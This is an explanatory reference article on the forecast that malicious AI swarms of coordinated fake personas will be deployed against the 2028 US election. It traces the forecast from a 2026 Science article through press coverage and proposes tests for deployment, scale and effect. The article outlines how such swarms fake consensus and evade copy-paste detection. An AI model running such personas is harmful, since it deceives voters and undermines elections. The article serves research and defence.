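# The forecast that AI swarms will be used in the 2028 US presidential election

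## The January 2026 warning and what it means by an AI swarm

A malicious AI swarm is a group of AI programs that pose online as many separate people and work together to sway what the public believes. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* on 22 January 2026, warned that such swarms could infiltrate online communities and fake broad agreement. Reporters at WIRED and the Guardian attached a date to the warning the same day. *Experts warn of threat to democracy from ‘AI bot swarms’* (Booth, Schroeder and Kunst, 2026), an interview in the Guardian, tied it to the 2028 US presidential election.

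The main text of the *Science* article doesn't mention 2028 or any other future year. It refers to "key political future events" and "upcoming elections", and describes the next few years as a chance to prepare. The article's warning and the 2028 forecast therefore need to be judged separately, because the warning could be right even if the date turns out wrong, and a good argument about the danger does little by itself to support a particular year.

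Americans elect their next president on 7 November 2028. The midterms, the congressional elections held halfway through a presidential term, took place on 3 November 2026, a little over nine months after the warning. The article ends with the hope that, with the right safeguards, such elections could become a proving ground for democratic AI governance. UBC News' *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), a release from one co-author's university, used the phrase differently, describing the next election as a possible proving ground for the swarms.

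### The authors and the kind of article they wrote

Twenty-two people signed the article. Daniel Thilo Schroeder, the first author, is a research scientist at SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation. He spent much of his doctorate studying how the theory that 5G masts spread COVID travelled across Twitter, as he told Hestvik (2026), in *Researcher warns against the influence of malicious AI swarms*. Jonas Kunst, the last author, is a professor of communication at BI Norwegian Business School and contributed equally with Schroeder. The others include Meeyoung Cha, the second author, of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy; Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia (UBC); and Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who runs the Philippine news outlet Rappler. Audrey Tang lists Taiwan's foreign ministry as an affiliation. Several of the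 rest are psychologists, and others work in political science, marketing, mathematics or the study of social networks.

That range suits the subject, since the argument covers software, crowd behaviour and election law. But *Science* ran the article as a Policy Forum, a section for argued articles about policy, not as a research finding. Ruhl, Posner and Ricketts, in *Engaging policy in science writing*, read all 220 Policy Forums from 2011 to 2015 and quoted the publisher's guidance to contributors: "Opinion is acceptable but other views should be acknowledged." Many of these pieces go through outside peer review, but not all, so readers can't tell from the label alone how closely anyone checked the claims.

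Ruhl and colleagues also graded each article by whether it stated a clear proposal, named who should act and specified the action. Slightly under 27% did all three. The swarm article would probably have met all three criteria, since it assigns separate tasks to platforms, AI laboratories and governments. It is advocacy by well-informed people and reports no new experiment. Its evidence comes from earlier work, with 15 references in the main text, so each factual claim is about as strong as the study behind it.

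### Language models, agents, personas and botnets

A large language model is an AI model that learns from large amounts of text and can then write, translate or summarise. ChatGPT is the best-known product that runs on one. By itself, such a model only responds to what someone types into it.

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks on its own. On social media, an agent might log in to an account, read a discussion, write a reply, check the response an hour later and decide what to post next. Several agents that interact form a multi-agent system, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network whose members may adapt to one another's behaviour and goals, and may cooperate or compete.

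A persona is an invented online identity with a name, a history and a writing style. A person can run one by hand, and influence operations (organised attempts to shift opinion, usually from a concealed source) used personas long before language models existed. A botnet here means a network of automated accounts under one operator. Older botnets mostly repeated the same message or followed a fixed script.

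### The five-part definition

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties. To illustrate these properties, suppose an operator wants people in one US state to doubt that officials count postal ballots honestly.

1. The set "maintains persistent identities and memory". One persona is a retired bus driver who has posted about fishing and a bad knee for eight months. When someone in the group asks about the knee, the answer fits the earlier posts.
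2. It "coordinates toward shared objectives while varying tone and content". The bus driver grumbles about a ballot that never arrived, a student persona jokes about the post office, and a young mother asks a worried question. All of them push the same doubt, and no two sentences match.
3. It "adapts in real time to engagement, platform cues, and human responses". The jokes draw replies and the grumbling sinks, so within the hour more of the personas are joking.
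4. It "operates with minimal human oversight". The operator types in a goal on Monday and looks at the results on Friday.
5. It "can deploy across platforms". The bus driver turns up in a Facebook group, on Reddit and under the local newspaper's articles, with the same life story in each place.

The five-part definition sets no minimum number of agents, though elsewhere the authors imagine a single adversary with thousands of personas. It also does not include motive or deceit, which the authors add with the word "malicious". The same technology could serve an open purpose. The authors allow that AI tools might broaden civic participation, for instance by helping people get past a language barrier, if people used them with clear disclosure and without impersonation.

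A small difference in wording also affects what counts as a swarm. In the article, the first four parts of the definition describe what the agents do, and only the fifth describes something they are able to do. City St George's, the London university where co-author Andrea Baronchelli works, put "can" in front of the whole list when it announced the article, and the Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* does the same. Under that looser definition, a network with the right abilities would qualify even if its operator never used them. The article's wording is the better standard for a forecast about deployment because it requires behaviour that somebody could observe.

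### How a swarm differs from a copy-and-paste botnet

An old-style botnet works by repetition. For example, 500 accounts post the same sentence about stolen ballots within ten minutes, and the platform's ranking software treats the burst of posts as interest and shows the claim to more people. Researchers call this coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning that the accounts pretend to be independent while acting under common direction. The repetition also makes the botnet easy to detect, since anyone who searches for the sentence finds all 500 accounts.

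With a swarm, the same 500 accounts might make 500 different remarks over three weeks, each in the style of the group where it appears. Searching for a repeated sentence would not find them, which leaves only their coordination to detect. *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, by Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, compares the old botnet to a megaphone and the swarm to a "coordinated social organism".

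The paper's main historical case is the Twitter campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran around the 2016 US election. 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content, and the study cited in the paper detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The paper uses the case to show that an operation that depends on human labour is expensive, posts slowly and can't test many versions of a message. It argues that AI can help remove all of these limits. Schroeder told Hestvik more bluntly that the 2016 operation reached very few people and that this has changed "because now you can scale up".

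That step is open to doubt, because the 2016 figures point to difficulty in reaching people, which cheap text alone doesn't solve. Bengio and colleagues note that getting content to an audience often costs more than making it. Schroeder and colleagues answer that agents could map social networks, join receptive communities and win followers there, though whether current systems can do this is a technical question. Schroeder and colleagues also concede that technical shortcomings may not fully explain the weak results of 2016, and that the Russian operators wanted to spread distrust as well as change minds.

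### Synthetic consensus

The main harm the article describes is synthetic consensus, its term for a false impression, created by many fake voices, that most people agree. In UBC Computer Science's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026), Schroeder described it as the illusion that "everyone agrees" and named it alongside false content as a danger.

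In rough outline, an operator would place personas in communities that rarely mix, such as a hunters' forum, a parents' group and a student chat. Each persona would raise the same idea in its group's own style, and other personas would like the posts to make the idea look popular. A real person who belongs to two of the groups would then hear it from both and conclude that people of different politics agree. According to Schroeder and colleagues, people adjust their opinions to their peers more than to evidence, so some real members would accept the idea and spread it themselves.

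The "wisdom of crowds", the finding that pooled judgements can beat those of experts, depends on people making up their minds separately. Ten friends who each try a restaurant and like it provide ten pieces of evidence, but ten reviews written by the owner under different names provide one at most, and a reader who counts ten will be far too confident. Kunst made this the central point in BI Norwegian Business School's *AI swarms threaten democracy* (2026), arguing that voices are no longer independent once a single actor controls thousands of unique profiles.

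A swarm campaign could therefore deceive people about how many others hold a view, even if every post were true or a matter of taste. Fact-checkers test statements one at a time, so they would have nothing to correct. Baronchelli described the change as one "from persuasion to the manipulation of perceived social norms".

Schroeder and colleagues list further harms. Swarms could harass journalists and politicians until they withdraw from public life, discourage selected groups from voting, or wear down confidence in courts and electoral commissions until postponing an election seems acceptable. They could also fill the web with fabricated chatter that later language models are trained on. If people suspect that strangers online are fake, they may turn their attention to celebrities and established names. Leyton-Brown thinks this shift is likely, and it would make it harder for grassroots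 messages to reach a wide audience.

Some of these harms are opposites. A swarm might create false agreement across political divides, or drive communities apart by feeding each its own version of events. People might believe the fake voices or stop believing anyone, and the paper suggests that some operators would welcome exposure because it also spreads confusion. All of these outcomes are possible, since different operators want different things. But a theory that counts belief, disbelief and withdrawal all as damage is hard to test, so a forecast based on it needs a narrower claim.

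### What the authors leave open

Schroeder and colleagues are more careful about certainty than the headlines that followed. They aim to separate documented trends from projections, and they write that the impact of swarms "is not predetermined". They present their claims about how swarms could harm democracy as conditional. They consider harm most likely where platforms reward coordinated messages and prioritize engagement over authenticity, as they believe most social media does today.

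They also name forces that could soften the effect. People are moving to smaller online communities and relying more on outlets that can vouch for their reporting. Platforms have a commercial reason to step in if users begin to leave, although the authors expect them only to reduce the problem to a tolerable level. In the article's second half, they propose safeguards to raise an attacker's costs, but don't promise that these will prevent every attack.

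The documented evidence in the paper includes deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video) from the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, fabricated news outlets, and laboratory experiments in which conversations with a language model shifted firmly held beliefs. The statement that AI-supported election interference "is no longer hypothetical" refers to the deepfakes in those campaigns. The passages about swarms mostly use "could" and "may".

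Accounts linked to the paper differed on how far swarms had developed. UBC News, drawing on Leyton-Brown, described full-scale swarms as still theoretical, while Marcus and colleagues wrote of "today's swarms, now emerging". These can both be true if UBC News meant the complete five-part system and Marcus and colleagues meant partial versions of it. Bengio and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence in February 2026 and found many real attempts to influence people with AI, but little systematic evidence that such manipulation was widespread or more effective than manipulation by humans.

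Kunst, whose remarks to WIRED are the main source of the 2028 date, made a similar distinction in the UBC Computer Science announcement. "We're not predicting outcomes," he said, but he added that the direction of the technology was clear and that coordinated AI systems make influence cheaper.

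## Tracing who forecast 2028 and in what words

Jonas Kunst made the strongest statement of the 2028 forecast in an interview with WIRED. According to the magazine's paraphrase, published the same day as the *Science* article, he did not expect swarms to have a massive impact on the 2026 midterms but thought it very likely that someone would deploy them to disrupt the 2028 presidential election. The Guardian also mentioned 2028 that day, in weaker terms and without naming a forecaster.

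By then Kunst and his co-authors had been working on the argument for about eight months. They had made several statements about timing, and the wording changed between their manuscript and the printed article, but neither text gives a year for the threat.

### Timing in the manuscript and the article

City St George's keeps an earlier manuscript by Schroeder and colleagues in its public repository. It has the same title as the article and lists 21 authors, but not Maria Ressa. Two of its web references were accessed on 16 May 2025, which gives a rough idea of its age. City labels the file as the accepted version, meaning the text that a journal has approved but not yet typeset, but it is more likely an earlier draft. It differs from the printed article in almost every paragraph, it has 58 references where the article has 15, and its citation line still has a row of zeros in place of an identifier.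 The public preprint by Schroeder and colleagues has almost the same text as the manuscript and also lacks Ressa's name.

City's catalogue entry, however, lists Ressa as one of Schroeder's co-authors, apparently because it copies the names from the published article. Anyone who quotes the manuscript but takes the names from the catalogue would credit her with words from a text she didn't sign.

The manuscript is more urgent in tone than the printed article. Its abstract calls the emergence of malicious swarms "an imminent development", and the authors ask for urgent action before such systems become entrenched. They also write that detection, simulation and defensive AI must be working "before AI swarm capabilities reach mass availability". They don't define mass availability, but presumably it means that almost anyone can buy or download a working swarm. That could happen well after the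 first government or company deploys one, so even a precise date for mass availability would not be a date for first use. The printed article omits all of these phrases.

The manuscript comes closest to giving a timetable when it discusses human control. The authors write that, in the near term, people will still steer the swarms and the agents will adapt only in limited ways. Over time, they expect a shift towards swarms that improve themselves. The printed article keeps only the later stage and uses a weaker verb, saying that swarms "may become increasingly self-optimizing".

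This cut matters because the printed article also adds a five-part definition of a swarm that wasn't in the manuscript, and one of the parts is minimal human oversight. In the authors' earlier account, people would steer the first swarms, so some of those swarms might not meet the later definition. The authors never said whether 2028 belongs to the near term or to the period after it.

Other edits also made the article more cautious. The manuscript's claim that a single adversary "can operate" thousands of personas became "could operate" in print. The print version also dropped "within days" from the claim that swarms may create an illusion of majority agreement, and changed "will inevitably" to "may" in the claim about platforms and users mistaking real people for bots.

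The revision removed the most urgent language about timing but made some other claims firmer. The manuscript said that without guardrails, swarms "could transform" scattered falsehoods into lasting manipulation, and the article changed this to "can transform". In both texts, the authors warn that operators could plant false stories for future language models to learn from. In the article, they added that this threat is "not theoretical" and pointed to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network of websites. Reviewers may have asked for some of these changes, or the authors may have reconsidered.

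The ending also changed. In the manuscript, Schroeder and colleagues give democracies a "brief but crucial opportunity" to get AI-run influence campaigns under control. In the printed version, they describe the next few years as an opportunity to manage the problem before "key political future events". That phrase fits the 2028 US presidential election, which falls less than three years after publication, but it also fits the French presidential election due in 2027 and arguably India's next general election, due in 2029. The passage alone doesn't identify a particular country or year.

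### The date in WIRED and the Guardian

WIRED's *AI-Powered Disinformation Swarms Are Coming for Democracy* (2026) gives the year 2028 in its paraphrase of Kunst. Neither the headline nor the summary under it, which warns of a "perfect storm" for people who want to spread disinformation, mentions a year.

In that paraphrase, Kunst expected the impact of swarms on the 2026 midterms to fall short of massive, and thought it very likely that swarms would be deployed in 2028. Because the first half of the forecast is about impact and the second is about deployment, both would be correct if operators ran swarms in both campaigns and changed very little in either. "Disrupt" describes what the operators would be trying to do, so the forecast doesn't amount to a prediction that swarms will be harmless in 2026 and harmful in 2028.

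WIRED paraphrased Kunst here instead of quoting him, so "very likely" could be his own phrase or the reporter's summary of a longer, more hesitant answer. The essay Kunst wrote with Gary Marcus and Daniel Thilo Schroeder links to WIRED's coverage. This is weak evidence that the paraphrase is fair, since Kunst would have had little reason to recommend an article that badly misreported him. The essay doesn't repeat the 2028 date.

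The year was much more prominent in the Guardian. The summary under the headline of the interview by Booth and colleagues cites "AI researchers" for the claim that the technology "could be deployed at scale to disrupt 2028 US presidential election". The article itself refers to "predictions" of deployment by 2028 but does not identify who made them. Kunst predicts in the article that coordinated bots will become a serious threat, but he gives no year.

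The phrase "AI researchers" could refer to Kunst alone, to Kunst and Schroeder, to all 22 authors or to somebody else. The publication database at SINTEF, Schroeder's employer, files the piece as an interview, so Schroeder and Kunst were evidently answering questions from the reporter, Robert Booth. They probably did not write the line about 2028 themselves, even though the database lists them as authors alongside Booth. Newspaper editors also often write the summary under a headline.

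The two outlets also made somewhat different claims. WIRED's "very likely" is a much stronger judgement than the Guardian's "could", which only means that something is possible. But the Guardian's version specifies "at scale", while WIRED's paraphrase sets no minimum size, so a swarm of 200 accounts working on the presidential race in one state might fit WIRED's wording but not the Guardian's. Combining the two to say that swarms are very likely to be used at scale in 2028 creates a third forecast, stronger than either original.

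In the announcement by UBC Computer Science, Kunst said, "We're not predicting outcomes". This may be consistent with the 2028 forecast, because an outcome could mean the result of an election or the eventual damage to democracy, and a person can expect an attack without claiming to know whether it will succeed. Kunst may also have been more careful in a prepared statement than in conversation with a reporter, but the first explanation is simpler because it makes all his known remarks consistent. In the same statement he mentioned a "capability curve" that makes influence cheaper, which is a rough reason to expect more swarms over time. He put no dates on the curve, so it doesn't explain why he would choose 2028 over 2027 or 2030.

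### From "proving ground" to "first real test"

The phrase "proving ground", which means a place where engineers or soldiers test equipment, also spread alongside the date, and its meaning changed along the way. In the manuscript, Schroeder and colleagues hoped that "upcoming societal decisions" could become a proving ground for democratic AI governance. In the printed article, they changed this to "upcoming elections". In both versions the hope depends on prompt action, which in the printed article includes careful measurement and shared oversight. If governments and companies take these steps, an election would show that the safeguards work.

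The University of British Columbia's press office kept the proving-ground metaphor but applied it to the swarms instead. "Researchers say the next election could be the proving ground for this technology," UBC News wrote, leaving out the authors' condition and their optimism. The sentence comes straight after a quotation from Kevin Leyton-Brown, under a heading about what experts fear, so readers could easily assume that he said it. The subtitle reads "the next major test may arrive sooner than expected", and the article ends with the question of whether people will "spot the invasion before it's too late".

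On 29 January, the science faculty posted a longer version of the UBC News release. It contains the same sentence in a calmer context, after a remark about pro-Kremlin networks, and Kunst's statement that the authors are not predicting outcomes appears at the bottom of the page. The UBC Computer Science version shares much of the faculty's text but has no sentence about a proving ground.

It's unclear which election UBC's press office meant. For American readers in January 2026, the next national election was the midterms that November. If the press office meant the midterms, its wording doesn't fit well with the WIRED forecast, since Kunst expected no massive impact in 2026. If it meant the next election in any democracy, the phrase doesn't refer to a particular date. Neither reading supports 2028 specifically, although "proving ground" and "2028" can easily sound like parts of one prediction.

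By 4 February the wording had changed again. SciTechDaily's *The AI Threat You’ll Never See Coming Is Already Talking to You* (2026), a rewrite of the UBC text, published under the university's name, says upcoming elections "may serve as the first real test of this technology". The plural "elections" makes the timing vaguer, but "first real test" sounds more definite than "proving ground" did. The headline goes further and presents the threat as already active. According to the summary beneath it, swarms "can now" imitate people well enough to manipulate political conversations, but the article later says that large-scale swarms "have not yet been fully realized".

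The wording changed from a hope about governance to a first real test of swarms in 13 days, though no single editor made a large change. UBC replaced one noun and dropped a condition, and SciTechDaily reworded UBC's version to make it sound fresher.

### How the claim changed in other coverage

Some of the stronger wording came from the authors' own institutions. The *Science* headline is that swarms "can threaten" democracy, which BI Norwegian Business School, where Kunst works, shortened to "AI swarms threaten democracy". In the article, an adversary "could" operate thousands of personas, but BI described in the present tense how thousands of personas work together "like a hive". A reader of the BI release might reasonably think that the authors had observed such a system.

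CXOTalk's *How AI Swarms Weaponize Disinformation*, the page for a long interview with Schroeder and Kunst, makes a stronger claim about the present. Its introduction describes swarms as having moved "from research concern to documented reality". As evidence, it cites campaigns with AI-generated content that targeted the 2024 elections in Taiwan, India and the United States. Those campaigns show that people used AI to make propaganda, but not that anyone ran a swarm. The difference matters to the forecast because predicting swarms for 2028 would require no foresight if they had already been at work in the 2024 US election.

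The date also appears without its source. AI CERTs' *Election Swarms*, an undated company blog post, is subtitled "The Looming 2028 Threat". It opens with the 2028 presidential race, cites "researchers" for the danger, and then turns to the definition in *Science*. The opening doesn't mention Kunst or an interview, so a reader who started here would probably assume that the year came from the *Science* article.

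While some others made the claim stronger, Newton's wording in The Debrief was, if anything, milder than the original article's. In *Malicious AI Swarms Could Hijack Democracy and May Even Go Unnoticed*, Newton wrote that AI "could potentially represent a significant threat" to democratic societies if nobody mitigates it.

The table sets out the main statements, with those about the date first and those about the proving ground after them.

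| Source | Date | Speaker | Wording | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and colleagues, manuscript | About May 2025 | 21 authors | Defences must work before swarms reach "mass availability" | Urgent, but no year |
| Schroeder and colleagues, article | 22 January 2026 | 22 authors | Action may reduce the risks before "key political future events" | Conditional, no year |
| WIRED interview | 22 January 2026 | Kunst, in paraphrase | No massive midterm impact; deployment to disrupt the 2028 election very likely | High probability, named year |
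| Booth and colleagues | 22 January 2026 | Unnamed "AI researchers" | "could be deployed at scale" to disrupt the 2028 election | Possibility, named year |
| Guardian interview | 22 January 2026 | Kunst | The threat will become real | Firm, no year |
| UBC Computer Science | Undated | Kunst, in a direct quotation | "We're not predicting outcomes" | No forecast of results |
| AI CERTs | Undated | The company's blog | "The Looming 2028 Threat" | Treats the threat as approaching |
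| Schroeder and colleagues, manuscript | About May 2025 | 21 authors | "upcoming societal decisions" as a proving ground for AI governance | Conditional hope |
| Schroeder and colleagues, article | 22 January 2026 | 22 authors | "upcoming elections" as a proving ground for AI governance | Conditional hope |
| UBC News | 29 January 2026 | Unnamed "researchers" | The next election as "the proving ground for this technology" | Possibility, election not specified |
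| SciTechDaily | 4 February 2026 | Unnamed "researchers" | Upcoming elections as "the first real test of this technology" | Possibility in more dramatic words |

### What Ressa, Leyton-Brown and the other authors said

Ressa is the best-known of the 22 authors, and publicity for the article used her name. BI Norwegian Business School introduced her as a Nobel laureate, ahead of "17 other academics", but gave the quotation about the danger to Kunst. None of the three UBC releases quotes her. She signed the article, which refers to upcoming elections without dating them. She has practical experience of the subject, since she runs Rappler and founded The Nerve, a data forensics and research consultancy, as Schroeder and colleagues disclose at the end of the article. That experience adds weight to her support for the general warning, but her signature isn't a forecast about 2028. A claim that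 she expects swarms in that election would need an interview in which she says so.

Leyton-Brown spoke more, mostly about consequences. His quoted remarks in the UBC releases concern trust in unknown voices on social media and name no election year. The strongest claim UBC News attributes to him, that swarms "could tilt the balance of power in democracies", appears outside quotation marks. His direct quotations also differ between releases. In the UBC Computer Science announcement, he allows that falling trust in strangers "might sound like a good thing" before he describes the drawback. UBC News removed that clause and joined the remaining words into one sentence, still inside quotation marks. The edit barely changes his meaning, but it is a reason to be careful with the exact wording of quotations in this coverage, and more so with paraphrases such as WIRED's.

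In a June 2026 profile, the Canadian AI institute Amii (2026) described Leyton-Brown as part of a global team looking for ways to counter swarms. That emphasis on defence is close to the original article's purpose.

Schroeder is quoted in the UBC releases describing how swarms test many versions of a message and amplify the ones that work, but he gives no date there either. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, co-signed the essay that describes swarms as "now emerging", which is a claim about the present rather than any election. Any of the 22 may have mentioned a year in another interview, but co-authoring an article that gives no year doesn't amount to endorsing the one a colleague later gave to a magazine.

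The forecast should therefore be attributed to Kunst, with a note that the wording is WIRED's. The Guardian's version supports only the weaker claim that unnamed researchers considered large-scale deployment possible by 2028. Attributing the forecast to "22 experts" would present one man's judgement as the whole group's, when some of the others might have chosen a different year or declined to choose one.

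The focus on an American election also comes more from the interviews than from the research. The *Science* article draws its examples from several continents, and the two researchers who spoke to the Guardian, Schroeder and Kunst, have since written about Africa. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, October 2026) discusses the risks for democracy and development there. Schroeder and Kunst are the only two of its 15 authors who also co-wrote the *Science* article.

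## Turning the forecast into a claim that can be checked

Nobody can score the Guardian's line that swarms "could be deployed at scale to disrupt" the 2028 election, because its defenders can call it right whether or not a swarm appears. If none does, they can say that one was possible but nobody chose to build it. Only proof that such a swarm was impossible would refute the claim, and nobody is likely to produce that.

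People also disagree about what probability such words express. In a survey that the CIA published, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers answered questions about 41 such expressions. They broadly agreed on what "likely" and "probable" meant, but not on "possible" or "might", and "could" is probably no clearer. They also disagreed about quantity words such as "few" and "many", so readers may disagree about "at scale" too. "Disrupt" is ambiguous because it can describe either what an operator is trying to do or what the operator achieves.

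### Three claims in one sentence

A reader can take the forecast in three ways:

- **Deployment:** somebody uses a malicious AI swarm against the 2028 presidential election.
- **Scale:** somebody uses a large swarm against it.
- **Effect:** a swarm measurably changes opinion, turnout or the result.

WIRED's paraphrase of Kunst fits the deployment claim, and the Guardian's line is closer to the scale claim. Neither outlet made the effect claim, but many readers of either probably inferred it.

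Proof that a swarm was deployed wouldn't establish its scale, because it might be a trial with 40 accounts. The lack of any detectable effect from Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign suggests that even a large swarm may have no effect. A small one might still have an effect, since thirty convincing accounts in one county's parents' groups might change some votes there. A measured effect would prove deployment only if researchers could trace it to a swarm and rule out advertising, news coverage and the candidates themselves as causes.

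### A test for each claim

No published source sets thresholds for these claims. The ones in the table are this reference's own proposals.

| Claim | What investigators must show | Who must confirm it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | At least 20 accounts posing as people posted about the election between 4 November 2026 and 7 November 2028. They had the first four swarm properties. For at least seven days running, people wrote, edited or approved no more than 5% of the posts. | Two independent organisations, at least one with internal records | 31 December 2029 |
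| Scale | The same, with at least 2,000 such accounts under one operator active in the same 30 days | As for deployment | 31 December 2029 |
| Effect | Deployment, plus a change in opinion, turnout or votes relative to a comparison group, with a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero | Two research teams working separately | 31 December 2030 |

The deployment test requires the first four of the five properties in the *Science* definition. It leaves out the fifth, the ability to work across platforms, because outsiders can rarely check an ability that an operator hasn't used.

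Schroeder and colleagues, in their October 2026 paper on Africa, also omit it from the five dimensions they use to separate a swarm from older automation. These are multiplicity (more than one agent), coordination, persistence, adaptation and collective agency (the system can share out tasks and revise its tactics with less human direction than usual). They treat each dimension as a matter of degree, which makes sense for research, but checking a forecast requires a cut-off.

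The same paper sorts campaigns into four levels. At the first level, people use AI to write or translate content. At the second, AI runs coordinated personas that people still largely direct. The third level is adaptive campaigns, in which agents change their messages or targets with reduced supervision. The fourth is "goal-revising malicious swarms", which also change their own intermediate objectives. Only the fourth level has "swarm" in its name, but the paper says elsewhere that a swarm doesn't have to revise its goals. The deployment test therefore requires at least an adaptive campaign.

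Autonomy will be the hardest property to prove, because a few employees working shifts with a chatbot could also produce fluent, varied posts at all hours. The best evidence would be the operator's code, an AI company's usage records or internal messages that show who decided what. Where those records are incomplete, Schroeder and colleagues suggest checking whether the system reassigns tasks after a platform removes some of its accounts, and whether people edited the AI-written messages. The 5% allowance lets an operator make spot checks, and the seven-day minimum excludes a brief test run.

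The threshold of 2,000 accounts comes from the *Science* article, where Schroeder and colleagues imagine one adversary with "thousands of AI personas". Two thousand is the smallest number that phrase can literally mean. Only accounts run by the agents should count, so a network of 5,000 scripted accounts and 100 autonomous ones would count as 100. A threshold of 500 or 10,000 could also be reasonable, but it should be chosen before the election. The minimum of 20 for deployment is only meant to exclude hobbyists' experiments. It is lower because the October paper says that scale isn't what defines a swarm.

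### Why reach is a poor substitute for effect

Investigators can see how far a campaign spread long before anyone can measure its effects. In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo sorts influence operations into six categories by how far they spread. Category One operations stay in one community on one platform, and Category Three operations reach several communities on several platforms. An operation reaches Category Four when mainstream media amplify it, and Category Five when celebrities, candidates or similar figures do. It reaches Category Six if it triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

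The scale would make a poor test of "disrupt", though it is useful for comparing operations quickly and Nimmo presents it as a guide to probable impact. A candidate who angrily shared a swarm's post could lift the operation to Category Five even if no voter changed their mind. A successful swarm might also rank low. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works for campaigns that seek to go viral but not for those that don't need wide exposure, such as ones that build relationships inside a community. The *Science* authors expect swarms to build such relationships.

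SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It argues that influence means a change in behaviour from what would probably have happened otherwise, and that visibility figures matter only if they help to estimate that change. The effect test follows this approach but also accepts changes in opinion, because the *Science* article is mainly concerned with opinion.

Changing the result would take much more than a measurable effect. Suppose a swarm reaches 100,000 voters in a state and persuades 1% of them to switch to the candidate who goes on to win there by 20,000 votes. Each of those 1,000 switches takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so together they account for 2,000 votes of the margin. Without the swarm, the same candidate would still have won by 18,000.

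### Who could confirm a swarm

The test shouldn't depend on US intelligence agencies alone, though they would be a natural choice. Just Security's *What Just Happened* describes how Tulsi Gabbard, as director of national intelligence, broke up the Foreign Malign Influence Center and moved its reduced functions elsewhere. According to Just Security, the center was the last federal body dedicated to tracking foreign states' interference in American elections and society. Nextgov's *Annual intelligence assessment doesn’t address foreign threats to US elections* (2026) reported that the intelligence community's 2026 annual threat assessment then left out foreign threats to US elections.

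The government is still working on the problem. Two officials now coordinate intelligence on election threats, according to Nextgov's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026), and their office promised midterm briefings comparable to those in earlier election years. A presidential notice in the Federal Register (2026) extended the national emergency over foreign election interference for a year from 12 September 2026. But these measures address foreign threats, and according to the *Science* paper, domestic politicians and parties are major sources of disinformation. A swarm run by an American consultancy could fall entirely outside the intelligence agencies' work.

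The test requires confirmation from two sources, because any one might have a reason to exaggerate or keep quiet. The sources can be platforms, AI companies, courts, government agencies or outside researchers. At least one must have internal records, since outsiders usually can't tell how much of the work was done by people rather than AI.

The test also needs a rule for what happens if nobody confirms a swarm. *Based on Meta's 2024 threat disruption reports, from where will the majority…* (vpsays, 2024) proposed a forecasting question about the origin of AI influence operations that would be void if Meta's reports reached no definite conclusion. That was fair for a question about origins, but the same rule here would mean the deployment forecast could never be scored false. A better rule is to score the claim as false if nobody confirms a swarm by the deadline, provided that at least one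 major platform and one outside research group have published reviews of the campaign. Without those reviews, the claim would be void. A score of "false" would mean that nobody had shown a swarm was used, which is weaker evidence of absence if swarms are hard to detect.

### An invented operation with 3,000 accounts

Suppose a platform removes 3,000 accounts in September 2028 that posed as voters in Georgia and Pennsylvania. Each account had a consistent life story and drew on a stored record of its earlier conversations. A language model worded every post differently, but all the accounts claimed that officials were throwing away postal ballots. The operation ran on two platforms. Every morning, four of the operator's employees studied the previous day's figures, chose a theme and approved the posts.

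This operation has three of the five properties: lasting identities, coordination with varied content and a presence across platforms. It doesn't adapt in real time, because employees make the changes once a day, and it doesn't run with minimal human oversight. It fails the deployment test, so its 3,000 accounts don't satisfy the scale test either. It belongs on the October paper's ladder with the coordinated personas that people direct. It may still be a serious influence operation, and headline writers would very likely call it an AI swarm.

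Now suppose the platform's records show that for three weeks, software chose the targets for 600 of the accounts, wrote their replies and dropped arguments that weren't working, while the employees checked 2% of the posts. If an outside team reviews the records and agrees, the operation passes the deployment test but fails the scale test, because only 600 accounts count. If the software had run all 3,000 accounts this way, the operation would have passed both tests.

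None of these versions passes the effect test. Even if the posts had 40 million views and a television host repeated the claim, which would put the operation in Nimmo's Category Four, nobody would know whether the operation had kept any Georgian at home. To find out, researchers would have to compare voters who saw the posts with similar voters who didn't.

### Turning "very likely" into a number

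The US intelligence community has a published scale for words that express probability. It appears in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
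| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, the forecast in WIRED would mean a probability between 80% and 95%. "Could" isn't on the scale, so the Guardian's version can't be converted to a probability.

A figure of 90% is a reasonable illustration of "very likely", but it is not Kunst's own estimate. The phrase is WIRED's paraphrase, and there is no sign that Kunst had an American intelligence directive in mind. Readers may also interpret "very likely" differently. In the CIA survey, policy officers consistently gave lower probabilities than analysts did for the same expressions.

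ODNI also separates the likelihood of an event from confidence in the judgement, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind it. An analyst could think a swarm very likely in 2028 but have low confidence in that view because no earlier election offers a clear precedent. In the directive, ODNI tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse them.

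The 90% would apply only to deployment. If there were also an even chance that a deployed swarm would be large, the probability of the scale claim would be 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. If one deployed swarm in ten had a measurable effect, the probability of the effect claim would be 9%. Even the deployment claim would have only a 54% chance of passing its test if there were a 60% chance that two organisations would confirm a deployment in time. The percentages other than the 90% are invented, but they show how requiring proof can reduce a confident forecast to nearly even odds.

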